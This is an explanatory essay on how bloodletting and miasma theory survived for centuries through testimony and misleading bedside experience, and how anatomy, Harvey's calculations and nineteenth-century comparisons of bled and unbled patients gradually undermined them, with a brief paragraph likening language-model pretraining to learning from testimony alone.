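# Long-lived false beliefs passed down by culture, and how contact with the world corrected them

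## Belief on testimony, and what humoral and miasma theory claimed

Humoral medicine is the doctrine that health depends on the right mixture of four fluids in the body, and miasma theory is the doctrine that foul air causes epidemics. Both go back to Greek writings of the fifth century BC, and both still had followers among qualified doctors in the nineteenth century. The remedy most closely tied to the four fluids was bloodletting, which meant opening a vein to draw off blood. According to Brain (1986), who translated the fullest ancient works on bloodletting, almost all Western doctors used it for more than two thousand years to treat many different diseases.

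A physician who bled feverish patients for forty years had constant chances to discover his mistake, whereas someone who believes a false report about a distant country may never get one. Perhaps teachers and books sustained the error despite what doctors saw. Or perhaps what doctors saw misled them, and would have misled an honest observer who had never opened a book. Paying more attention to patients than to books could have corrected the error in the first case, but if experience itself was misleading, a doctor could observe patients all his life and only grow more confident in the mistake.

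### Why people believe what they are told

To believe something on testimony is to accept it because others have said or written it, without checking it. Most of what anyone knows about history, medicine or distant places comes this way. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought no kind of reasoning was "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*).

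Philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker. Reductionists require positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable, and those reasons cannot themselves rest on testimony. Non-reductionists say the hearer may believe the speaker unless there is some reason for doubt. One objection to reductionism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces to the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, is that checking testimony in general would mean confirming a mass of facts in medicine, biology and history at first hand, and hardly anyone has the time or the means. Asking another witness doesn't help, because that witness's reliability would need checking too. Some testimony is easy to check, such as a friend's report that he has a new puppy, which one can go and see. It was harder for a medical student to check his professor's claim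 that bleeding cures fever, because watching a bled patient recover did not show him that the bleeding had caused the recovery.

Cultural transmission is the passing of beliefs and practices between people and generations by teaching, copying and reading. Children learn from their parents, other adults such as teachers, and one another. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* cites work showing that harmful traits can persist when people learn them from someone other than their parents. Academic medicine passed almost entirely from teacher to pupil.

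Copying is still useful because finding things out takes time and effort. *Formalising prestige bias* describes a trade-off in which a person who learns alone makes that effort and gets current information, while a copier avoids it but risks getting outdated information. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that copying at random need not leave people better off than learning alone. When there are few copiers, most of the people they copy have learned for themselves. As copiers become more common, they copy one another more often, and their information becomes outdated.

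People therefore choose whom to copy. Judging every possible teacher by results takes a long time, and a single performance is a poor guide to skill. *Acculturation and market integration are associated with greater trust among Tanzanian Maasai pastoralists* gives this as the reason for prestige bias, the preference for learning from people to whom others freely defer, because a reputation averages over many performances that the learner never saw. Conformity, the disproportionate copying of whatever is most common, helps a newcomer in a place where the residents already know what works. In experiments that *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reviews, participants copied prestigious people only when prestige went with success and they could not see success directly. But a healer's reputation is a useful guide only if someone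 who contributed to it could tell whether the treatment had worked or the patient would have recovered without it.

### Three grades of contact with the world

Contact with the world means any way facts can bear on a belief, and it comes in three grades: seeing outcomes, comparing outcomes with and without the supposed cause, and intervening so that groups differ only in that cause. Suppose a healer bleeds 100 people with a fever and 82 of them recover, but the bleeding has no effect.

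A healer who only sees outcomes has 82 successes to remember. The body's own defences account for them, as *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful* explains, and an illness that comes and goes will supply such successes repeatedly. Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme states to be followed by milder ones whatever anybody does, adds to the impression. Patients send for help on their worst days, so the days after tend to be better. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* gives the example of blood pressure, which varies even between readings minutes apart. In the simplest case, where two readings have the same average *m* and spread and correlate at *r*, people whose first reading was *x* will average *m* + *r*(*x* − *m*) at the second. With an average of 130, a correlation of 0.6 and a first reading of 170, the expected second reading is 154. A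 healer who treated everyone at 170 would see an average fall of 16 points and could easily take the credit.

Testing a treatment requires a comparison group of people who did not get it. If 82 of 100 fever patients recovered after a healer bled them, and 58 of another 100 recovered without bleeding, bleeding would appear to have saved 24 lives in a hundred even if it did nothing. This can happen through confounding, in which a second difference between the groups mimics an effect of the treatment. Here that difference is severity. In this town 90% of mild cases and 50% of severe ones recover, with or without bleeding. The healer bled 80 mild cases and 20 severe ones, so 72 + 10 = 82 recovered. The untreated group had 20 mild cases and 80 severe ones, so 18 + 40 = 58 recovered.

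Some Greek medical writers advised physicians to turn away patients who were hard to cure. Lloyd (1978), in *Hippocratic Writings*, quotes a treatise that defines medicine partly as refusing cases "in which the disease has already won the mastery". Another writer advised doctors to avoid certain bad fractures if they had a respectable excuse.

The difference disappears if the healer chooses whom to treat by drawing lots among all 200 patients. Each group will then have about 50 mild and 50 severe cases, and about 70 patients in each will recover. A lottery can also reveal harm. If bleeding lowers everyone's chance of recovery by ten percentage points, but the healer selects the patients himself, 72 bled patients recover against 58 unbled ones, so bleeding still appears to help. With a lottery, 60 bled patients recover against 70 unbled ones. Circumstances occasionally sort similar people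 into exposed and unexposed groups without a lottery, which historians of medicine call a natural experiment.

### The four humours

The standard version of humoral theory comes from *The Nature of Man*, a lecture in the Hippocratic Corpus, a collection of about sixty anonymous treatises, most written between 430 and 330 BC. Lloyd attributes at least most of the lecture to Polybus, the son-in-law of the physician Hippocrates. According to the lecture, the body contains blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile. A person is healthy when these humours are well mixed in the right proportion, and feels pain when one of them runs short, builds up or separates from the rest. Each humour has its own qualities and season. *History of Medicine* (2002) describes how physicians also matched the four humours to the elements of the Greek philosopher Empedocles.

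| Humour | Qualities | Season | Element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | hot and wet | spring | air |
| Yellow bile | hot and dry | summer | fire |
| Black bile | cold and dry | autumn | earth |
| Phlegm | cold and wet | winter | water |

Polybus offered evidence that the humors vary with the seasons. He said that phlegm is the coldest of the fluids to the touch, and that people spit and blow their noses more in winter and get nosebleeds in spring. He also said that if a man took the same emetic in each of the four seasons, his vomit would be most phlegmatic in winter and darkest in autumn. Some of this is good observation. The two biles were more doubtful, and Muslim Heritage's *Humoral Pathology* calls them rather hypothetical substances that later physicians argued about a good deal.

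Humoral physicians treated illnesses with their opposites, prescribing rest for illness from exertion and fasting for illness from overeating. By the same reasoning, they treated an excess of blood by letting some out. In the first century AD, the Roman encyclopaedist Celsus wrote in *De Medicina* that opening a vein was an old practice, but that doing it for almost every illness was new.

Other Greek authors listed different humors. According to Fukushima's *The Emergence of Black Bile in Humoral Theory*, *The Nature of Man* is the only treatise in the Hippocratic Corpus with the canonical four. One author counted water in place of black bile, and another traced all disease to bile and phlegm. Fukushima gives most of the credit for the success of the four-humor theory to Galen, a Greek physician who worked in Rome in the second century AD. Galen promoted *The Nature of Man* as the authentic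 teaching of Hippocrates, whose reputation helped settle which theory later doctors learned.

Galen also relied on Hippocrates' authority to defend bleeding. He wrote three works on the subject, which *Galen on bloodletting* (1986) dates to 162–163, about 175 and 193–194. According to *Galen, venesection and the Hippocratic Corpus* (2010), he claimed in them that Hippocrates had bled patients in most diseases and in the most acute ones. In *Galen's Book on Venesection against the Erasistrateans in Rome* (2010), he describes physicians who would not open a vein even for a patient suffocating from an excess of blood. They were treating a woman of about twenty-one who had a red face, a cough and some difficulty breathing. They bound her limbs with wool and told her to fast, but Galen wanted to bleed her. The family trusted the other doctors more because they were older and knew the household,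 so he gave way for the time being. In later centuries, Galen's own prestige encouraged doctors to bleed their patients.

Galen's medicine reached the universities through Persia. According to *Rabies in medieval Persian literature*, the physician and philosopher Avicenna (980–1037) began his *Canon of Medicine* in about 1012 and finished it between 1020 and 1025. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Avicenna xiii. The influence of Avicenna on medical studies in the West* traces the book's later history. Gerard of Cremona translated it into Latin at Toledo in the second half of the twelfth century. A papal bull of 1309 lists it among the optional textbooks at Montpellier, lecturers at Paris were using it by 1330, and German universities later adopted it. Most universities dropped it in the later sixteenth century, but Padua and two Spanish universities kept it compulsory well into the eighteenth. By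 then some professors used the set text mainly as an occasion to teach newer knowledge.

The leading sixteenth-century critics of Avicenna were humanists, scholars who wanted to revive ancient learning. They complained that he had garbled the Greeks, and they replaced his work with newly recovered Greek and Latin medical books. They were checking his text against older ones, and made little use of evidence from patients.

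Medieval arguments over how much to bleed patients were similar. The Corpus of Electronic Texts' *Rosa Anglica*, a medieval medical handbook, discusses whether to keep bleeding a feverish patient until he is faint. It cites Galen in favour and the philosopher-physician Averroes against, and quotes Avicenna both for bleeding to that point and for moderation. The case in favour also includes an appeal to practice, "many folk have I cured entirely thereby". The handbook therefore passed on experience along with doctrine, but that experience consisted only of seeing outcomes.

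Bloodletting also outlived its first rationale. For *The Open Body Closed*, Drakman (2024) read more than 8,000 annual reports by nineteenth-century Swedish provincial doctors and found that they bled patients chiefly to restore regular flow in the body, not to balance the humours. In England in 1859, the physician Thomas Chambers was still drawing lessons from Galen's Roman lecture. In *The Bloodletting Question in Olden Times*, he worried that doctors would now fail to bleed patients when they should. Because the belief in bloodletting survived a change in its justification, it did not depend on any one book, which is some evidence that experience also supported it.

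### Corrupted air

*The Nature of Man* also contains an early argument that air causes epidemics. Polybus reasoned that when many people catch one disease at the same time, their habits cannot be the cause, since the disease strikes young and old, men and women, drinkers of neat wine and drinkers of water. He concluded that the cause must be something they all share, namely the air they breathe. He advised patients to eat less so that they would breathe less, and to leave the district if they could.

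Polybus's comparison counts against diet as the cause. But neighbours share wells, vermin and each other's company as well as air, so it doesn't show that the air, rather than one of these, is responsible.

Later writers held that the bad air, or miasma (from the Greek for pollution), rose from rotting animal and vegetable matter, marshes, refuse, and the breath of crowded people. The theory predicted disease in dense cities, in hot, damp country, and beside swamps and sewage. These predictions were largely right, though smell was not the cause. Marshes breed the mosquitoes that carry malaria, whose name comes from the Italian for "bad air," and filth gets into drinking water.

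Miasma theory also gained support because acting on it could improve health. The sanitary movement began in Britain in 1838 with an official inquiry into the physical causes of fever in London, and the reformer Edwin Chadwick became its leader. Its remedies were sewers, paved streets and clean water. Draining filth away removes both the stench and the germs, so people in a town that followed the advice could become healthier and credit the cleaner air. Stench and contaminated water tended to occur together, and their effects were not distinguished until the cholera outbreaks of the mid-nineteenth century. Germ theory replaced miasma theory in the last decades of that century. In 1880, the French army doctor Alphonse Laveran found the parasite that causes malaria.

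### Room for every outcome

Believers in both theories could explain away failed predictions and treatments. Polybus expected diseases that began in spring to end by autumn, and those that began in autumn to end by spring. If a disease lasted longer, he classed it as belonging to the whole year. When a patient recovered after being bled, the physician could conclude that he had removed an excess of blood. If the patient died, the physician could conclude that he had bled him too little or too late, or had blamed the wrong humour. He could never measure the proportions of the humours in a living body, so he could always infer them afterwards from how the patient had fared.

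Greek doctors recognised this trick in their competitors. *The Sacred Disease*, a Hippocratic treatise on epilepsy, complained of faith-healers who took the credit when a patient recovered and blamed the gods when he died. Lloyd shows that physicians had their own way to escape blame. *Prognosis* recommended announcing in advance which patients would die. *Fallacies of esoteric medicine* describes similar habits among modern alternative practitioners, who credit the treatment when patients improve, insist that things would otherwise be worse when nothing changes, and call a decline a "healing crisis".

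Defenders of miasma theory could also explain away contrary cases. If people on a filthy street stayed healthy, defenders could credit their strong constitutions, and they could blame the wind for carrying poison to a clean street where people fell sick. When a disease plainly passed from person to person, they could adopt a compromise that historians call contingent contagionism, which held that a fever might spread between people in impure air but not in pure air.

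Some physicians who held these beliefs kept honest records. Two books of the Hippocratic *Epidemics* describe 42 cases and report, without excuses, that 25 ended in death. But these records covered only outcomes and had no comparison group, so a reader who believed in the humours could explain every case by them. Miasma theory was easier to test because it tied disease to particular places, and an investigator could compare the number of sick people in each.

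### A learner with only the text

A language model is a computer program that learns from a corpus, a very large body of text. In pretraining, developers split the corpus into short pieces called tokens. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. In symbols, it lowers the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens). This formula doesn't measure whether the text is true, so a token from a page of Galen in favour of bleeding counts as much as one from a page reporting a trial that went against it. Everything the model learns from in pretraining is testimony, including other people's accounts of their experiments. Developers can add other kinds of feedback later, but pretraining offers no patients to watch, compare or assign to treatments at random.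 If testimony was what kept bloodletting alive, the model ought to inherit such errors wholesale. If misleading experience did more to sustain it, the corpus may also contain records of the better contact with the world that corrected such errors, and the outcome depends on what the model learns from those records.

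## Measurements and trials that tested Galen's medicine and bloodletting

Galen described the body's structure as well as its diseases, and anyone who dissected a corpse could check the structure. The Flemish anatomist Andreas Vesalius, who taught at Padua, checked it part by part in *De humani corporis fabrica* (1543). Galen had written that the lower jaw has two bones and the breastbone seven, but Vesalius found a single bone in the jaw and three parts in the breastbone. Galen had also described a fine network of arteries at the base of the brain, the *rete mirabile*, where he thought the body refined its spirits. Sheep and oxen have this network, but humans don't. Vesalius concluded that Galen had dissected apes and other animals but never a human body.

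By then Italian anatomists had been dissecting human bodies for more than two centuries. Mondino de' Liuzzi dissected at Bologna in about 1315, and universities used his manual for generations. But dissections served mainly to illustrate the book. The professor read aloud from a high chair while a surgeon cut and an assistant pointed to the parts. Bodies were scarce and rotted within days, and if a part did not match the text, onlookers could decide that the body was unusual. Vesalius admitted that he too had trusted Galen more than his own eyes. When he dissected a human head in public, he used to keep the head of a lamb or an ox nearby to show his students the network he could not find in the human one.

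Jacobus Sylvius, who had taught Vesalius in Paris, defended Galen by arguing that human bodies had changed since Roman times. The defence did not last, because other anatomists could open a body and count the bones. Testimony had sustained this error, and observation corrected it once anatomists stopped expecting the body to match the text. Treatments are harder to judge by looking than a jawbone is, because a fever patient may recover with or without them. Vesalius himself did not question bleeding. *Stimulation vs. Depletion* (Fraser, 1861), a London physician's history of the subject, lists him among the writers who argued over which side of the body to bleed in pleurisy.

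### Harvey's arithmetic

Galen taught that the liver constantly makes new blood from food and that this blood flows through the veins to the body, which uses it up. In *De motu cordis* (1628), the English physician William Harvey calculated how much blood the liver would have to make. He had found that the left ventricle of a dead man's heart held more than two ounces. He supposed that each beat pushes out only a fraction of that, and he tried values of half an ounce, three drachms and one drachm (an ounce is eight drachms). Valves stop this blood from flowing back into the heart. He assumed 1,000 beats in half an hour, although he thought that some hearts made two, three or even four thousand.

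| Blood per beat | Blood in 1,000 beats | In pounds of 12 ounces |
|---|---|---|
| half an ounce | 500 ounces | 41 lb 8 oz |
| three drachms | 375 ounces | 31 lb 3 oz |
| one drachm | 125 ounces | 10 lb 5 oz |

Nobody eats and drinks ten pounds every half hour, and the flesh could not absorb so much. Harvey made the same calculation for a sheep. At a third of a drachm per beat, its heart would pump about three and a half pounds of blood in half an hour, and he had found by measurement that a sheep's whole body holds no more than four pounds. The heart must therefore be pumping the same blood round again. His estimates for the human heart, equivalent to between 4 and 16 litres in half an hour, were far too low, as a resting heart pumps about 150. The mistake did not weaken his argument, because any larger figure makes Galen's account even less plausible.

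Doctors kept bleeding patients for more than two hundred years after this discovery, and Harvey himself still recommended it for many diseases. He had shown where the blood goes, but not whether losing some of it helps a sick person. He even used the bloodletter's bandage as evidence for circulation. When tied moderately tight around the arm, the bandage stops blood from returning through the veins while the deeper arteries keep delivering it. The veins below the bandage swell, so a small cut there can drain a lot of blood.

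The discovery of circulation also gave doctors a new reason to bleed patients. Drakman points to the Dutch physician Herman Boerhaave (1668–1738), who pictured the body as a system of pipes carrying fluids under pressure. On this view, opening a vein could relieve tension or clear a blockage. The Swedish doctor Carl Jacob Ringblom explained bleeding this way in 1804, writing that it lets the remaining blood move more freely. According to Fraser, medical writers after Harvey still argued about whether to open a vein in the arm, the foot, the tongue or the temple.

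### A challenge by lot and a trial by turns

In about 900, the Persian physician al-Razi wrote that he had bled one group of patients and deliberately left another group unbled. He concluded that bleeding had saved the first group. The passage, which *Trial, Controlled* quotes, includes no figures, and al-Razi could have put the patients with the best chances in the group he bled.

In the 1640s, Joan Baptista van Helmont, a wealthy Flemish physician and chemist, proposed a way to prevent this. His challenge to the humoral doctors was published in 1648, more than three years after his death. *A challenge to Galenic medical theory and practice*, a commentary in the James Lind Library, an online collection on the history of testing treatments, includes a translation. Van Helmont wanted to take 200 or 500 poor people with fevers, pleurisy and similar illnesses from hospitals and army camps, divide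 them into two groups, and cast lots to decide which side would treat each group. He would treat his group without bleeding or noticeable purging, and his opponents would treat theirs as they saw fit. Both sides would then count the funerals. Each side would stake 300 florins, and van Helmont swore to adopt his opponents' doctrine if he lost.

The Latin is unclear about whether the lots decided which doctor got which ready-made half or which half each patient joined. A single draw between two ready-made halves would favor neither doctor in advance, but one of them could still end up with much sicker patients. Separate draws for 500 patients would usually spread the sickest about evenly. Van Helmont also set no date for counting the funerals. And because he meant to give his patients his own remedies, the contest would have compared two systems of treatment that differed in more than bleeding.

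Van Helmont's trial almost certainly never took place. The James Lind Library argues that he would have boasted if he had won, and that if he had lost he could hardly have published the challenge with its promise to recant. His opponents had little reason to accept, because their theory held that two people with a fever had different imbalances in different constitutions, so it made no sense to treat hundreds of fever patients as cases of one disease. Van Helmont did not need the result to reject bleeding either. Donaldson (2017) concludes in *The 'bloody Moloch'* that he opposed it because of his own theory of disease, and that seeing the harm it did to a patient who had lost too much blood strengthened his view.

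The first numerical report of such a comparison comes from Alexander Lesassier Hamilton, a British surgeon who served with the Portuguese army in the Peninsular War. In his 1816 Edinburgh thesis, he described a hospital that assigned 366 sick soldiers in rotation to three surgeons, 122 to each. Hamilton and a colleague named Anderson never bled anyone, and the third surgeon did. According to the James Lind Library's *Alexander Lesassier Hamilton's 1816 report of a controlled trial of bloodletting*, Anderson lost two men, Hamilton four and the third surgeon thirty-five. The death rate was therefore 29% with bleeding and 2.5% without it.

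Chance cannot explain such a large gap, and taking patients in turn should have given each surgeon a similar mix of cases. But only one of the three surgeons used bleeding, so the gap could also reflect other differences between him and the other two, such as carelessness. Hamilton wrote, however, that all the patients had the same care and comforts as nearly as possible.

It is also doubtful whether the trial happened. Hamilton never mentions it in his very detailed diaries, and his biographer, Lisa Rosner, thinks he almost certainly made it up. Iain Milne and Iain Chalmers, writing for the James Lind Library, see no strong reason to doubt him. They point out that he noted every patient's name, age, disease, diet and treatment, and that the army publicly commended his hospital work. But a man who recorded that much might be expected to mention an experiment on 366 soldiers, so their reply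 does not explain why it is missing from his diaries. Either way, his report had no visible effect on medical practice, and historians took notice of it only after an archivist catalogued his papers in 1987.

Meanwhile, Edinburgh doctors were bleeding their patients more than before. In 1819, a reviewer of Benjamin Welsh's *A Practical Treatise on the Efficacy of Blood-Letting in the Epidemic Fever* complained that doctors had gone from forbidding bleeding in fever to prescribing almost nothing else. Welsh supported the practice with cases and tables from the hospital he ran.

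### Louis and the numerical method

In Paris, the physician François Broussais taught that every fever came from an inflamed organ and could be cured by putting leeches on the skin above that organ. France imported 42 million leeches in 1833. Pierre-Charles-Alexandre Louis, who had spent years collecting case records and performing autopsies in Paris hospitals, doubted the theory. He used the records to compare groups of patients, an approach that became known as the numerical method. He published his study of bleeding as an article in 1828 and as a book in 1835.

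The James Lind Library's *The bloodletting controversy* describes the main comparison. Louis selected 77 pneumonia patients who had been in perfect health before they fell ill, and grouped them by the day they were first bled.

| | First bled on days 1–4 | First bled on days 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 41 | 36 |
| Average age | 41 | 38 |
| Deaths | 18 (44%) | 9 (25%) |
| Length of illness | 3 days shorter on average | |

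Louis called the difference in deaths "startling and apparently absurd". He noticed that the patients bled on the first day included nearly twice as many people over fifty as those bled later, and thought this must have greatly affected the number of deaths. He also considered whether the patients bled late were already past the worst of the illness, but he compared how severe the symptoms were in the two groups and found no difference.

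Every patient in the study was bled, so the comparison could show only whether early bleeding was better or worse than late bleeding, not whether bleeding itself helped or harmed. Grouping patients by when they were first bled also makes early bleeding look more deadly than it is, because a patient who dies on the third day cannot have been bled late. The same grouping makes early bleeding look better at shortening the illness, because someone first bled on the eighth day has been ill for at least eight days, while someone bled on the second may be well by the sixth. These effects could partly explain both of Louis's results.

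The groups were also small. In 1840 the French physician Jules Gavarret criticised Louis for treating a single death rate as conclusive. As the James Lind Library recounts, Louis had reported that 37% of 140 typhoid patients died, and Gavarret calculated that chance could have produced a rate from 26% to 49%. For a death rate *p* among *n* patients, his limits were *p* ± 2√(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The same formula gives the pneumonia patients ranges of 22% to 66% for early bleeding and 5% to 45% for late bleeding, which overlap widely.

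In *P. C. A. Louis and the birth of clinical epidemiology* (1996), Alfredo Morabia reanalysed Louis's original data. Like Louis, he found that survivors bled early seemed to recover sooner, but that early bleeding may have raised the number of deaths. The difference in deaths has a *p*-value of 0.07, meaning that if the timing made no difference, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. Morabia also found some mistakes in Louis's averages, which had made the case against bleeding look slightly weaker.

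In *Recherches sur les effets de la saignée dans quelques maladies inflammatoires*, Louis described a better comparison than his own study. During an epidemic, doctors would give one treatment to five hundred patients "taken indiscriminately" and another to five hundred more selected in the same way. Critics objected that no two patients are alike. Louis replied that this was why doctors had to count, because individual differences would balance out in large groups. They balance out reliably only if nobody chooses who gets which treatment, but doctors had made that choice in Louis's study.

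He concluded that bleeding had a limited effect but still had its place in severe inflammations of important organs. Drakman quotes him complaining that prejudice led some readers to think he had rejected it.

Supporters of bleeding had figures too. Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud, who bled pneumonia patients heavily, claimed to lose between one in eight and a half and one in twenty. He contrasted this with the deaths of six of the fifteen patients Louis had treated with tartar emetic, an antimony compound that causes vomiting. A reviewer of *An Essay on Clinical Instruction* thought that something besides the treatment must explain such differences, since death rates also varied widely among heavily bled groups. In *Practical Treatise on Pneumonia, Considered as It Occurs at Different Ages*, Grisolle compared his own results with Bouillaud's. Bouillaud took an average of four pounds five ounces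 of blood from each patient, while Grisolle took about two and a half pounds and did just as well. Grisolle concluded that the extra two pounds had done no good. His finding counted against heavy bleeding, but like Louis he was comparing bled patients with other bled patients.

### Vienna and Leipzig

Josef Dietl, a hospital physician in Vienna, treated some pneumonia patients without bleeding them. He wrote a book on bleeding in pneumonia, *Der Aderlass in der Lungenentzündung* (1849), and medical journals abroad repeated his figures. The American editorial *Treatment of Pneumonitis, Etc* (1852) reported that 17 of the 85 patients he bled died (20%), as did 22 of the 106 he gave tartar emetic without bleeding (21%) and 14 of the 189 who received neither treatment (7%).

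The editor of another journal asked whether the patients were old or young, well fed or badly fed, and whether their disease was of the strong or the weak type. Dietl's summary did not answer these questions, and he had not assigned the treatments by lot. The editorial accepted the objections but still concluded that a very large proportion of pneumonia patients recover without active treatment. Doctors who had always bled such patients had never had the chance to learn this. But the editorial also argued that one patient might need bleeding to survive while it took away another's last chance, and that everything depended on the physician's judgement. Dietl's figures could hardly count against this belief, since a believer could always suppose that the wrong patients had been bled.

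Dietl later reported on 750 more pneumonia patients, treated from 1847 to 1850 in a Vienna hospital that had stopped bleeding pneumonia patients in 1844. *Of Bloodletting in Pneumonia* (1853) summarises the results. Sixty-nine patients (9%) died, all of whom also had another illness. The series had no comparison group. Breathing was very difficult for 515 of the patients, and Dietl granted that bleeding undeniably relieves this for a time. A doctor who bled a suffocating patient would see his breathing improve, and could easily mistake this temporary relief for evidence that he would survive.

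Carl Wunderlich's figures from Leipzig, however, favored bloodletting. In *On Bloodletting in Pneumonia* (1857), he reported that 3 of 47 patients (6%) died after he opened a vein, compared with 13 of 76 (17%) who lost no blood at all. He left out patients who had arrived dying. He also reported that the illness stopped at once in 10 of 18 patients bled on the first or second day.

Dietl's results in Vienna suggested that bleeding killed pneumonia patients, while Wunderlich's in Leipzig suggested that it saved them. Confounding is a likelier explanation than bleeding having opposite effects in the two cities. Doctors commonly held that bleeding suited the young and strong, and those who followed that rule would have bled the patients who were already more likely to recover. A London physician, Routh, in *The Experience of Various Kinds of Treatment in Pneumonia* (1855), found that death rates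 ranged from 3% to 31% across some 7,000 published cases and attributed much of the variation to age, sex and other illnesses. At Guy's Hospital in London, where doctors used both bleeding and tartar emetic, 24% of all pneumonia patients died, but only about 2% of those with no other disease did. A hospital that admitted fewer complicated cases could therefore report a low death rate with almost any treatment.

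### The Edinburgh dispute

By the time these figures appeared, Edinburgh doctors had largely given up bleeding. Warner (1980), in *Therapeutic Explanation and the Edinburgh Bloodletting Controversy*, traces the change through the city's epidemics. Relapsing fever arrived in 1817, and patients had a hard, fast pulse, a high temperature and delirium. Wine and cold water did not help, and within a few months doctors were bleeding almost every fever patient. In the next epidemic, from 1826 to 1829, they usually took 20 to 24 ounces at a time and stopped when the patient fainted. Bleeding slowed the pulse, cooled the body and let delirious patients sleep. Relapsing fever also breaks by itself after several days, so doctors saw many recoveries that they could credit to bleeding.

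Typhus followed in 1831. Doctors began by bleeding as before, but these patients fainted after losing two or three ounces, so doctors turned to alcohol and other supportive treatment. One physician at the Royal Infirmary permanently gave up bleeding for fever during that epidemic. By the mid-1850s bleeding had become rare in pneumonia too. Doctors could see the harm immediately at the bedside, and that was enough to stop the practice without a trial.

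Most of the city's leading physicians still believed that bleeding was right in principle, though they no longer did it. William Pulteney Alison, the senior figure among them, argued that inflammatory diseases had changed since the early 1830s, from a strong type that called for bleeding to a weak type in which patients could not bear it, so he thought doctors had been right both to bleed patients earlier and to stop when the diseases changed.

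Everyone agreed that the prevailing fever had changed, and Alison thought it reasonable to suppose that pneumonia had changed as well. He had seen weaker forms of inflammation in his own patients. He also pointed to the homoeopaths, who gave extremely diluted medicines and did not bleed, and whose pneumonia patients did surprisingly well. Alison took their results as further evidence that the disease had become milder, though they might also have suggested that bleeding had never been necessary.

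Other doctors instead thought that the human constitution had weakened, and blamed city life, tobacco, tea, coffee and railway travel. Warner finds that the theory had a real basis in the fever epidemics, and that doctors stretched it to cover pneumonia largely because they feared for their profession's standing. Many had bled patients heavily as young doctors, and revered teachers who had done the same. Sylvius had defended Galen similarly three centuries earlier, but a change in the type of a disease was harder to disprove than a change in the number of bones in the jaw, because doctors could no longer examine the patients of the 1820s.

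John Hughes Bennett, a professor at the university, attacked the theory in a lecture to students in 1855, and the argument reached its height in the city's medical society in 1857. He had begun practising after the years of heavy bleeding and had trained in France and Germany, where he learned to use the microscope. He believed that fluid leaks from the blood vessels during inflammation, and that the body must turn this fluid into cells before clearing it away. He thought this process takes nourishment, so bleeding slows recovery. He fed his patients beef tea and wine. Part of his theory was also wrong. He believed that cells form from tiny granules in the fluid, but biologists later established that cells come from other cells.

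In *Treatment of Inflammation* (1864), Bennett reported 3 deaths among 105 pneumonia patients, compared with 222 among 648 at the same infirmary between 1839 and 1849. A year later, in *On the Treatment of Pneumonia by Restoratives*, his count had reached 129 patients and 4 deaths. Of those 129, all 105 with no other illness had recovered. Some were vigorous young labourers and others were worn-out seamstresses, so he did not think a general weakening of disease or of the body could explain the result.

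The comparison is less impressive than it looks. His patients were about thirty on average, and he left out a few who had arrived dying and others whom colleagues had partly treated. He warned that a hospital's general records include people admitted at the point of death. If the 648 earlier cases included such people, the two groups were very different. The results from Guy's Hospital also show that nearly all patients with uncomplicated pneumonia could survive bleeding and tartar emetic together.

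Nine of Bennett's uncomplicated cases had lost blood before he saw them, and all nine recovered. The eight whose length of illness was recorded were ill for about 21 days on average, compared with 13 for his patients with pneumonia in one lung and 17 for those with it in both. But one of the eight was ill for 55 days. Without that patient the average falls to 16, so this one case accounts for most of the apparent harm.

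### Adding up the nineteenth-century deaths

*The possible effects of iron loss from bloodletting on mortality from pneumonia* (Brabin, 2021) collected published results from hospitals in Europe and one in Boston. Of the 2,648 patients who were bled, 527 (19.9%) died, compared with 447 (12.8%) of the 3,486 who were not. Bled patients were therefore 1.55 times as likely to die (95% confidence interval 1.38 to 1.74).

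That range accounts only for chance. As Brabin notes, doctors mostly studied unbled patients later, after bleeding had gone out of use, so hospitals, diets and diagnosis may have changed by then. Four hospitals in the collection supplied results for both bled and unbled patients, so comparing the two groups within each hospital at least keeps the place the same.

| Hospital and physician | Deaths with bleeding | Deaths without bleeding |
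|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, Huss | 120 of 1,040 (11.5%), 1840–47 | 161 of 1,576 (10.2%), 1848–55 |
| Vienna, Dietl | 17 of 85 (20.0%) | 36 of 295 (12.2%) |
| London, Todd | 4 of 25 (16.0%), 1840–47 | 6 of 53 (11.3%), 1847–59 |
| Edinburgh, Bennett | 222 of 648 (34.3%), 1839–49 | 3 of 115 (2.6%), 1849–63 |

The death rate was higher with bleeding in all four comparisons, but the size of the difference varied widely. Stockholm had by far the most patients, and its difference of 1.3 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Edinburgh had the largest difference but, because of Bennett's exclusions, probably the least comparable groups. Without the series Bennett reported from Edinburgh, the overall death rates become 14.7% with bleeding and 13.2% without.

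The unbled patients had often received other harsh treatments. Dietl's 295, for example, include the 106 who took tartar emetic and died about as often as those he bled. Another 648 were patients of Giovanni Rasori in Milan, who treated them with antimony; 22% died. If Rasori's series is also excluded, the death rate without bleeding drops to 11.1%. The records suggest that bleeding did some harm in pneumonia, but they cannot show how much.

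The size of the harm determines whether a working doctor could have noticed it. If bleeding raised the death rate from 12.8% to 19.9%, a fair trial would need about 420 patients in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference by the usual modern standard. If the true effect were as small as the difference in Stockholm, the trial would need almost 9,000 in each. Louis had 77 patients altogether. A physician could have compared his patients carefully and honestly all his life without discovering the harm.

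The records also show an apparent benefit. Among 103 survivors in Paris and Boston, those bled within two days of falling ill recovered in about 12 days on average, and the others in about 18. Brabin suggests that bleeding may have deprived the bacteria of iron, which they need. This is possible, but the way of grouping patients that affected Louis's results would produce the same pattern even if losing iron had no effect. Nobody has tested bleeding for pneumonia in a randomised trial.

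### Why doctors stopped

Carter's *The Decline of Therapeutic Bloodletting and the Collapse of Traditional Medicine* opens by quoting the philosopher Joseph Agassi's 1969 claim that doctors abandoned bleeding only after tests had refuted its benefits. The dates do not fit this claim well. Broussais's theories had already lost support when Louis's book came out in 1835, though the leech trade was still enormous, and Edinburgh doctors had stopped bleeding most fever patients by 1833. Dietl and Bennett published their figures later. Louis still recommended bleeding in some cases, and nearly everyone in the Edinburgh debate sided with Alison.

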